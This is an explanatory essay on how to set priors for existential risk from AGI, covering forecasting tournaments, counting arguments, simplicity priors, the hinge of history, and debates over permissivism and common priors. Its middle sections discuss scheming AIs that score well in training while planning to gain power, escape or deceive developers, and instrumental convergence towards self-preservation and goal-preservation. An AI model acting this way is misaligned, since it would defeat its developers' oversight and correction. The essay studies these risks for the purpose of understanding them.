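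The most ambitious attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar explains that 169 superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning. The organisers offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

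The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts of risk from all causes combined. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%.

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. In odds, they differed by a factor of about seven on extinction by nuclear war, compared with eight on extinction by AI. Experts gave extinction by nuclear war a median probability of 0.55% and superforecasters gave it 0.074%, according to figures in the discussion below the announcement. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

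This suggests that much of the disagreement came from a general prior about how fragile humanity is, rather than from arguments specific to AI. It isn't proof, because the risks are connected. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists make viruses has good reason to think both risks are high.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. A commenter on the announcement reported that 51% of experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who signed up for such an unusual project were especially open to unorthodox ideas, including AI risk. Nobody tested this, but the possibility is a reason not to treat 3% as the view of AI experts in general.

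Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. But even a careful Bayesian wouldn't change their mind on hearing an argument for the second time, and many of the experts already had considered views. Several participants gave more mundane explanations. One said a comment thread had never changed their beliefs, and wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then.

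### How the question changes the answer

The same project found that the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The two answers are almost 20 bits apart, a larger gap than the one between 1% and 99%.

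An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter agreed but noted that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a great deal. Neither wording is neutral, since a percentage encourages people to choose a number between 1 and 99, while the lightning example encourages them to think of tiny risks.

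*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) lists more cases. In a survey by AI Impacts, the median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years depending on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". One of the researchers behind the panel replied that the two are not obviously equivalent. That is fair, but someone who takes a prior from such a survey usually sees only one of the dates.

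The post also criticises how the institute reported one survey result. The panel's experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by then. A person who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 23% of colleagues to say it was, would answer 23%. The institute corrected its report, but anyone who had already adopted the 23% as a prior had mistaken a forecast of the panel's answers for a probability of rapid progress.

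### Counting the same argument twice

Even a perfect survey is hard to combine with arguments. Suppose Alice learns that experts put the risk at 10% and adopts that as her prior. She then reads an argument for AGI risk that she thinks has a likelihood ratio of 10. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%.

This is a mistake if the experts had already heard the argument and judged it as she does. Without the argument, they would have been at odds of 1 to 90, or about 1.1%. Their 10% already includes it, so Alice should stay at 10%.

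She can still disagree with them about the argument's strength. If she thinks the ratio should be 30 and knows that they used 10, she can multiply their odds by 3, which gives a probability of 25%. But then she needs a reason to trust her judgement of the argument over that of the people she chose to defer to. She would also need to know what ratio they used, and survey respondents are rarely asked for it.

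Double counting can also lower an estimate. A superforecaster who gives extinction by AI a 0.38% chance has probably already considered how rarely predictions of doom come true, so someone who adopts the 0.38% and then lowers it because of that record is counting the same evidence twice.

Combining several sources increases the risk of counting the same evidence more than once. Traders in a prediction market have read the expert surveys, and the experts have read each other. If 2,000 researchers all rely on the same three essays, their agreement provides much less evidence than 2,000 independent opinions would.

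### Short-range accuracy and forecasts for 2100

Deference is harder because the people with the best record on short-run questions do not share a view about the long-run risk. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

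| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat the two sets of forecasts as rival hypotheses, each of the four results favours the experts by a ratio of between 2 and 4. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, or 6 bits, but that treats the results as independent. They all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the evidence is probably worth only one or two bits.

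The experts did worse on green technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid change in whatever they study, and did better on AI because it happened to change rapidly.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the trend algorithm still did at least as well. So over this time horizon, the historical record was at least as good a guide as the experts. But an algorithm that assumes no change would also predict human survival every year, and it would be right until the year humanity went extinct.

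AI has continued to surprise forecasters in 2026. In the spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the institute noted.

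Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September. However, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written six years after a survey of 352 AI researchers, judges their predictions for 32 milestones "just right" overall.

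Superforecasters have revised their views more than experts have. The panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. In 2026, superforecasters also thought a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050 was slightly more likely than experts did (70% against 62%).

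None of this shows who is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The accuracy scores are noisy because they rest on only 38 questions, so they could hide a modest correlation. Still, the result gives no support for dismissing either side as bad forecasters.

Another measure did favour the sceptics. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, and Karger and colleagues found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. However, people with unusual opinions often overestimate how many others share them, and some unusual opinions are correct.

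More short-range questions wouldn't easily settle the matter, because the groups disagree about a rare event. Suppose superforecasters gave each of many independent dangers a 0.38% chance and experts gave each 3%. If none of them happened, it would take 87 cases to favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 10. Human extinction is only one case, and the forecasts could be scored only if it didn't happen.

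Short-range results can still matter indirectly, by changing how fast someone expects AI to progress. The 2026 panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Someone who accepts these medians and moves from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should multiply their odds of catastrophe by about 5, a change of 2.4 bits. That is substantial, but less than a third of the 7.7 bits that separated the sceptical and concerned groups in 2023.

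## Priors taken from counting possibilities

Someone who distrusts every reference class can try to set a prior by counting possibilities instead of past cases. We don't need records of past draws to give the top card of a well-shuffled pack a 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of spades, because we have no reason to expect one card more than another. The principle of indifference generalises this by assigning a probability of 1/n to each of n possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them over the others.

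Applied to AGI, the rule seems to imply a 50% prior for existential catastrophe. AGI either causes one or doesn't, so a person with no idea which will happen should consider both equally likely. The commenter on Zoellner's post who started from about 50% seems to have reasoned this way.

The 50% prior depends on listing exactly two possibilities. Someone equally ignorant might list four: AGI causes an existential catastrophe, does lasting but limited harm, changes little, or makes life much better. If each is equally likely, catastrophe gets 1/4. Without learning anything about AGI, the same person could then split catastrophe into extinction by a virus, extinction by war and permanent loss of control, which makes three of the six possibilities catastrophic and brings the total back to 1/2.

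The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose all you know is that AGI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. If you spread your probability evenly over the years, the chance that it arrives within 10 years is 9%. If you spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 1 to 10 years gets as much as 10 to 100, the chance is 50%. Laplace's rule of succession has the same problem. It spreads probability evenly over the unknown chance of success p, which gives the first trial a 1/2 probability of success. Spreading it evenly over the square root of p would give 1/3.

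*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- 1/3, if you choose the chord's two ends evenly around the circle
- 1/2, if you choose its distance from the centre evenly along a radius
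- 1/4, if you choose its midpoint evenly over the circle's area

The question has no answer until someone says how the chords are produced. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) point out that cards and dice avoid this problem only because people shuffle cards and make dice so that each result comes up equally often. They mention a repair proposed by the philosopher Michael Huemer, which allows indifference only about the variables that explain the others. That helps when people agree on which variables those are, but they often disagree about this in the case of AGI.

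### Counting the goals an AI could have

Most counting arguments about AGI concern its goals. An AI could end up with any of an enormous number of goals, and few of them are compatible with humanity staying in control. So unless something steers the AI towards those few, it will probably have one of the others.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a version about AIs that deceive their developers. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, little by little in whatever direction earns a higher score. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is an AI that seeks a high score as part of a plan to gain power later, which it will use for some goal of its own. The argument then runs as follows:

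1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly, such as doing the task its developers set.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now helps it get power later, whatever it wants the power for.
3. So there are more possible high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

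Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so without some reason why it wouldn't, the possibility deserves substantial weight. One consideration against this is that training penalises long-term goals whenever they lead an AI to give up reward now. Overall, Carlsmith estimates a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

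Belrose and Pope put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two estimates are not for exactly the same thing, but in odds they differ by a factor of about 330, or 8.4 bits. This difference is larger than the one between the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 discussion.

Their main objection is that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false. A network that has learned to add must give the correct answer to each new problem, while one that has only memorised its training problems can give any answer. There are vastly more ways to memorise, so counting implies that training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new problems, which is called overfitting. Belrose and Pope do the count for an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers.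 The number of ways to answer all the sums while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits. The share of these that also get more than half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute, yet the network learned to add. Researchers have deliberately made overfitted networks by rewarding failure on additional problems, but ordinary training avoids them.

Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher quoted at the start, replied that this objection is invalid because it rests on a basic mathematical mistake, counting behaviours instead of programs. Training searches through programs, and many programs can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network can hold a program of 1,000 binary digits. If a rule for addition takes up 200 of them, the other 800 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰⁰ programs add. If a table of memorised answers takes up 700, only 300 are free, so 2³⁰⁰ programs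 memorise. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will learn to add, and the overfitting example no longer discredits counting itself.

A schemer can have a simpler goal, which takes up less of the program, but it also needs the means to understand its training and decide when to deceive. The simpler goal therefore doesn't establish that schemers outnumber non-schemers, and nobody knows how to count the two for a real network.

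One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to a difference between overfitting and scheming that seems to me the crux. An overfitted network fails on new problems, while a schemer gets them right too, whatever its goal is. Each of the 992 sums has 19,999 possible answers, so together they provide about 14,000 bits of information about which function to learn. Training can therefore find an extremely rare function, so the rarity of good goals is not by itself cause for alarm. But if two goals lead to the same answers throughout training, those answers provide no information for telling the goals apart.

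A few training examples that separate two goals can be enough to teach an AI the intended one. Another commenter described an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of getting the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this. That AI was far too simple to scheme, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that would go for the coin only during training.

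Carlsmith replied that a guess made in ignorance can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. If all you know is that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, you should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob loves Mexican food would change that guess, but wouldn't show that it was unreasonable. This is a fair defence of counting as a starting point, though it also implies that a little knowledge of how training selects goals should outweigh the count. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives a biological example. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly.

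### Simplicity priors

Counting programs leads to a general recipe for priors. Among all programs of n binary digits, a hypothesis that fixes L of them leaves n − L free. If every program is equally probable, the hypothesis gets a prior of

**2ⁿ⁻ᴸ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᴸ**

so each extra digit of description halves its probability. This is a simplicity prior, a mathematical form of the old advice to prefer simpler explanations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to programs of any length. The prior of an event is then the total weight of all the programs that produce it.

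That total matters for a composite hypothesis, meaning one that can be true in several ways. "AGI causes a catastrophe" is short, but it covers many futures, some of them very complicated, so its length is a poor guide to its probability.

A deeper difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. Language A might have a short word for a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, while language B has a short word for institutions that notice and correct their mistakes. The lengths below are invented.

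| | Language A | Language B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AGI causes a catastrophe" | 10 digits | 16 digits |
| "Society adapts to AGI" | 16 digits | 10 digits |
| Prior odds of catastrophe | 64 to 1 | 1 to 64 |

If these are the only two possibilities, catastrophe has a prior of 98.5% in language A and 1.5% in language B. Each person prefers the hypothesis that is simpler in their own language, and their log-odds differ by 12 bits.

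The invariance theorem limits how far apart they can get. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x. For any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that, for every x,

**|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c**

This is true because anyone can run a program from language B in language A by putting a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the program. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. Switching languages can lengthen one hypothesis by up to c and shorten its rival by up to c, so it can change the prior odds by a factor of up to 2²ᶜ. In the table, c must be at least 6.

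The theorem guarantees a finite gap that stays the same however complicated the hypotheses are, so enough evidence favouring one hypothesis over the other will overcome it. But the gap may not be small. A translator between real programming languages can easily take thousands of bits, and even c = 1,000 would allow the odds to differ by a factor of 2²⁰⁰⁰. That hardly matters when compressing a huge file, but it matters for probabilities, because moving from 1% to 99% takes only about 13 bits of evidence. The theorem also doesn't identify the right language, make two languages agree on which hypothesis is simpler, or ensure that decisive evidence will turn up. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program.

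Belrose and Pope add that it doesn't help to choose a language in which likely hypotheses get short descriptions, because calling a hypothesis simple would then only repeat that it is likely.

For questions about an AI's goals, researchers can look for the right notion of simplicity in the network itself, by studying which functions training favours. Belrose and Pope think the evidence so far counts against scheming, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. Researchers could not run a comparable experiment to find the right language for describing humanity's future.

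### Choosing desires at random

An AI could be dangerous without wanting anything harmful for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that certain means are useful for a wide range of goals: staying alive, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. He took it as a reason to think that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people.

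Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis by stating exactly what "a wide range of goals" means. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every possible world a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are random, subject to three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Numbers above that expectation are as likely as numbers equally far below it.
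- Learning the number for one world reveals nothing about the number for any other.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If the only options are to seize resources or leave them alone, random desires give us no reason to expect Sia to seize them.

With more than two options, some biases appear. For example, Sia favours acts that leave less to chance, at least if the random numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The value of an act with one certain outcome is a single random number. The value of an act with four equally likely outcomes is the average of four random numbers, which varies only half as much, so the act is less often the best option (and less often the worst).

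Sia also tends to keep options open. Suppose someone offers five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If the five values come from the same distribution, the first prize is the best only one time in five, so Sia waits with a probability of 80%. For a similar reason, Sia tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get a different prize. If the three prizes' values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

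Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources. Even the preference for more choices can favour risking death. If a safe option ends the game, while each round of Russian roulette that Sia survives brings another choice, Sia is biased towards playing. A bias towards an act also doesn't make the act likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

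The most questionable condition is that knowing how much an agent values one world doesn't help predict how much it values another. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. Desires with this kind of pattern might make resources useful far more often than Gallow's random desires do.

Another objection is that the result for pairs compares one complete plan with another. Even if no plan that starts with acquiring resources is more likely to be best than any plan that doesn't, the best plan will probably start that way if far more plans do. In a discussion of an early draft, Gallow accepted that Sia is somewhat biased towards early acts that open up more plans, but noted an opposing bias because such acts leave more to chance, and didn't know which bias would be stronger. Gallow also thought that critics should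 object to how the model spreads probability over desires, and asked them which distribution they would use instead, which is a reasonable question for anyone who says that "most" goals lead to catastrophe.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments is still being investigated. They also point out that an agent can want power without wanting to destroy everyone else. States, for example, seek power but don't obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

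### Our place in history

Counting can also produce an extremely low prior. Suppose AGI will settle the future of a civilisation that lasts for billions of years and spreads to other stars. The people alive when it arrives would then be among the most influential who ever live. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that we should be very reluctant to believe this about ourselves. He measures a person's influence by how much good they can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them.

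The argument relies on the self-sampling assumption: before looking at the evidence, you should reason as if you were a random member of everyone who ever lives. Your prior for being among the m most influential of n people is then m/n, just as a random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its 100 funniest. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come. The prior for being among the million most influential is

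**10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸**

or one in a million trillion.

Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in 100 million. Raising that to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about 10 million, or 23 bits. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI can provide evidence that strong, since a randomised trial with a just-significant result provides a likelihood ratio of about 3.

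Ordinary evidence can sometimes overcome a very low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people rightly believe what they see when someone deals the cards. But if the cards come out in perfect order, it is more likely that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history resembles the perfect order, because there is a plausible alternative explanation, which is that we find our own time especially vivid and are reasoning badly about it.

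Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has substituted a different claim. Most people who call this a critical time do so because they fear humanity may die out soon. MacAskill's version of the claim includes a vast future population, so anyone who knew it to be true would know that extinction was not imminent. Mogensen therefore treats the size of the future population as uncertain.

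Let N be the number of people still to come, including those alive now, in millions. The prior for being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N. Suppose you hold one raffle ticket, and a coin toss decides whether it is the only ticket or one of 999. The expected number of tickets is 500, but your chance of winning is just over 50%, not 1 in 500, because you are certain to win if yours is the only ticket.

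The correct prior follows in two steps. If N is known to equal n, the self-sampling assumption gives

P(among the top million | N = n) = 1/n

Averaging over the possible values of N, weighted by their probabilities, gives

**P(among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)**

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen takes to be 7.7 billion people, is the last. In that case N is 7,700, so this possibility contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700 to E(1/N), or about 1 in 77,000. That is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's 10⁻¹⁸. If the other 90% all goes to a future with a trillion trillion people, it adds less than 10⁻¹⁸. But 1/E(N) is still about 10⁻¹⁸, because the huge future dominates E(N).

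The calculation shows that the prior can't prove the danger is tiny. Someone who gave this generation only a one in a million chance of being the last would still get a prior about 100 million times higher than MacAskill's. The 10% is an assumption, so the calculation doesn't show that the danger is real.

For AGI, centuries are a more natural unit to count than people. In an earlier draft, which Mogensen quotes, MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. The expected number of centuries is then at least a million, and MacAskill derived from this a prior of one in a million that this century is the most influential. But if this century has a 10% chance of being the last, it has at least a 10% chance of being the most influential one left, because there would be no later centuries to compare it with.

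Mogensen's reply helps less with the idea that AGI will determine how a very long future goes. If such a future exists, the self-sampling assumption still makes it very unlikely that our century is the decisive one. The same might apply to an AI takeover that leaves trillions of AIs in charge, depending on whether those AIs count as part of the population you are randomly drawn from.

However, people today know more about their position than a random draw would. MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual because humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can affect everyone, and because the economy is growing at a rate that can't last. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill notes that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth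 should also see at least a 10% chance that it falls within our 10,000-year period.

Spreading the 10% evenly over the 100 centuries in ten thousand years gives this century a probability of 0.1%. Raising that to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about 110, or 6.8 bits. That is a demanding standard for an argument about AGI, but far less than the 23 bits that MacAskill's figure of a hundred trillion people seemed to require. The even spread also relies on the principle of indifference, and someone who already has good evidence that AGI will arrive this century has a reason to reject it.

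## When a prior can be called unreasonable

Neither the historical record nor a count of possibilities determines a single prior for AGI risk. Suppose Alice and Bob are both well informed and have talked at length, but Alice gives an existential catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and Bob gives it 20%. Their odds differ by a factor of about 250, or 8 bits. When Bob asks Alice to justify her number, she answers that it is her prior.

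That answer still leaves her open to some criticism. Her credences have to be consistent, so she can't give extinction by AI a probability of 0.2% and an existential catastrophe from AI 0.1%, because the second includes the first. Bob can also ask which arguments her 0.1% already takes into account. But the laws of probability rule out neither 0.1% nor 20%, since each can belong to a consistent set of credences.

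### Uniqueness and permissivism

Philosophers disagree about whether the evidence imposes a further limit. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any given claim. Permissivism is the view that it sometimes permits several.

If uniqueness is true and Alice and Bob have the same evidence, at least one of them is being irrational, and both may be if the right number is 3%. If permissivism is true, both may be rational, but Alice can't take that for granted, because a permissivist could think that the evidence about AGI permits only probabilities from 1% to 10%.

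The usual case for permissivism starts from ordinary disputes. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, borrows the example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, though none seems unreasonable. One objection is that people rarely have exactly the same evidence. Schoenfield answers that palaeontologists get nearly all their relevant evidence from the same books and papers. This answer works less well for AGI, because someone's estimate may depend on years of watching software projects fail or governments handle emergencies, and they can't easily share that experience.

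Uniqueness also seems too exact. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, asks whether there is just one rational credence that scientists will bring back the Tasmanian tiger before 2035. Similarly, it is hard to believe that 3.1% could be a rational credence for AGI risk if 3.2% is not. But this objection doesn't help Alice much, because standards too vague to separate 3.1% from 3.2% might still rule out 0.1% or 20%.

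In 2005 the philosopher Roger White argued that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose you have no evidence about a claim and take one of two pills at random. One pill makes you believe the claim and the other makes you disbelieve it. If you remember taking the pill, you can't reasonably keep the belief, since the opposite is just as likely to be true. White thinks a permissivist is in the same position. If Alice admits that 20% is as rational as 0.1% on her evidence, then on his view she has no more reason to trust her reasoning than to trust a pill.

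Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by their own standards, which for a Bayesian include their priors. Having a standard partly involves thinking that it tends to lead to the truth. So Alice can regard Bob's standards as rational and still expect her own to be more accurate.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Calculated from Alice's prior, the expected score is 0.001 for her own 0.1% and 0.041 for Bob's 20%. Calculated from Bob's prior, it is 0.16 for his own forecast and 0.20 for Alice's. Each expects to score worse with the other's prior, so each should refuse a pill that would give it to them.

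But every prior passes this test, including 99.99%. Smith objects that Schoenfield's view leaves people no room to question their own standards, since they can judge those standards only by using them. Schoenfield accepts that people can't justify their standards independently, but says defenders of uniqueness can't either.

Another defence of permissivism is that several methods might be equally reliable. Smith describes an imaginary case by Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people share the same evidence but reason about it differently. On every question, nine get the right answer and one, unpredictably, gets the wrong one. Each person is right 90% of the time, so it seems reasonable for each to trust their own method.

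But suppose you are in that room and learn that a particular person disagrees with you. Each of you is equally likely to be the odd one out, so your confidence should fall from 90% to 50%. Some permissivists accept this and say that several attitudes are rational only while people don't realise it. That wouldn't help Alice, who knows about Bob. On the other hand, she has no track record showing that Bob's method is as good as hers.

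### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, people who compare credences can't go on disagreeing. The conditions, as Aaronson sets them out in *The Complexity of Agreement*, are:

- They have the same prior.
- They are honest and update by Bayes' rule.
- Their credences are common knowledge: each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

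Their credences must then be equal, even if they have different evidence and never reveal it.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob both know that a die is fair, and they want to know whether it shows either 3 or 4. A referee tells Alice whether the number is low (1–3) or high (4–6), and tells Bob whether it is 1–4 or 5–6. Both know the referee's rules. Suppose the die shows a 1.

1. Alice knows it is 1, 2 or 3, and says 1/3. Bob learns nothing, because she would also have said 1/3 if the number were high.
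2. Bob knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and says 1/2. If he had heard "5–6", he would have said 0.
3. Alice says 1/3 again. If she had heard "high", she would now know that the number is 4, and would have said 1.
4. Bob concludes that the number is low, and moves to 1/3.

Alice never changed her number, but Bob learned something when she repeated it. They agree on 1/3, although the die shows neither a 3 nor a 4. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number they agree on is accurate.

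To prove this in general, let C be everything that remains possible given what is common knowledge (in the example, 1–3). C divides into cases according to what Alice might privately know. Her credence in the event E is common knowledge, so it has the same value, a, in every case. Its average over C is therefore also a, and that average is P(E | C). The same reasoning for Bob gives P(E | C) = b. With a common prior there is only one P(E | C), so a = b.

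Without a common prior, the last step fails. Suppose Bob thinks the die is loaded, so that 3 comes up half the time and each other number one time in ten. Once he knows that the number is low, his probability for a 3 is 0.5/0.7, or 71%. Alice's stays at 33%, and further discussion will not lead them to agree.

Aaronson showed that agreement need not take too long. Two people with a common prior can very probably get their credences within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Real conversations look quite different from the ones in the theorem. In the theorem, if Bob says 5% and Alice replies 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. In a real conversation, he might move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness.

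The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 discussion knew each other's estimates and still disagreed widely after eight weeks, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed. Different priors would explain the disagreement, but so would faulty reasoning or doubt about whether the other side reasons well. When Alice says "that is my prior", she is choosing the first of these explanations, which is the most flattering to both her and the person she disagrees with.

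### Hanson on where priors come from

If Alice and Bob have different priors, something must have caused the difference. The influence of their careers, friends and kindergarten teachers comes through experience, so a Bayesian would treat it as evidence and look for the prior further back. Perhaps only genes would then be left to explain the difference.

Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that a rational person's prior must fit their beliefs about how they got it. His later blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* gives an example. If you learned that someone had just put a probe in your brain and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to change it back.

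To make this exact, Hanson imagines a stage before anyone has a prior, when it is still uncertain who will get which. Alice's credences at that stage are her pre-prior, q. Hanson's condition, called pre-rationality, is that

**q(catastrophe | who got which prior) = Alice's actual prior for catastrophe**

In one possible history, Alice gets the 0.1% prior and Bob gets the 20% prior. In another, their priors are swapped. The condition requires q to assign a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% given the first history and 20% given the second. Alice must therefore believe that AGI is 200 times as likely to cause a catastrophe in the history where she gets the higher prior.

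If Alice thinks that she and Bob got their priors from a genetic lottery that has nothing to do with AGI, swapping the priors would tell her nothing about the danger. Her probability of danger would have to be the same with or without the swap. Hanson makes the same point about siblings who might inherit a gene for optimism, since whether optimism is justified doesn't affect who gets the gene. To keep a different prior, Alice has to think that the process that produced hers tracked the truth better than the one that produced Bob's.

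The post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses a counterexample by Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two times in three or one time in three. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about other coins, which is absurd. Hanson would say that the robot should correct its belief instead. The post agrees that something is wrong with the robot, but points out that it breaks no law of probability and that Hanson doesn't explain how it should correct itself. A commenter on Hanson's side replies that a theory can identify a fault before anyone knows how to fix it in general.

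The lack of a remedy matters in practice because, even if Alice and Bob decide that their difference is due purely to genetic luck and agree to average their credences, the result depends heavily on how they average them.

A deeper objection is that nobody actually has a pre-prior, so it isn't obvious why anyone should have to meet a condition on pre-priors. The post also contrasts Hanson with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that every justification has to stop somewhere. On that view, you don't have to abandon a prior just because the process that gave it to you was biased. Schoenfield goes further and says that, among people with rational standards, those whose standards lead to more true beliefs are just lucky. Hanson's main disagreement with Schoenfield is that he thinks you can't knowingly rely on having been luckier than everyone else.

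Hanson's argument is strongest when people know what caused their priors to differ and the cause has nothing to do with AGI. If Alice's and Bob's priors differ only because she is cheerful and he is anxious, it is hard to see why either should keep their prior unchanged.

### Explaining priors away

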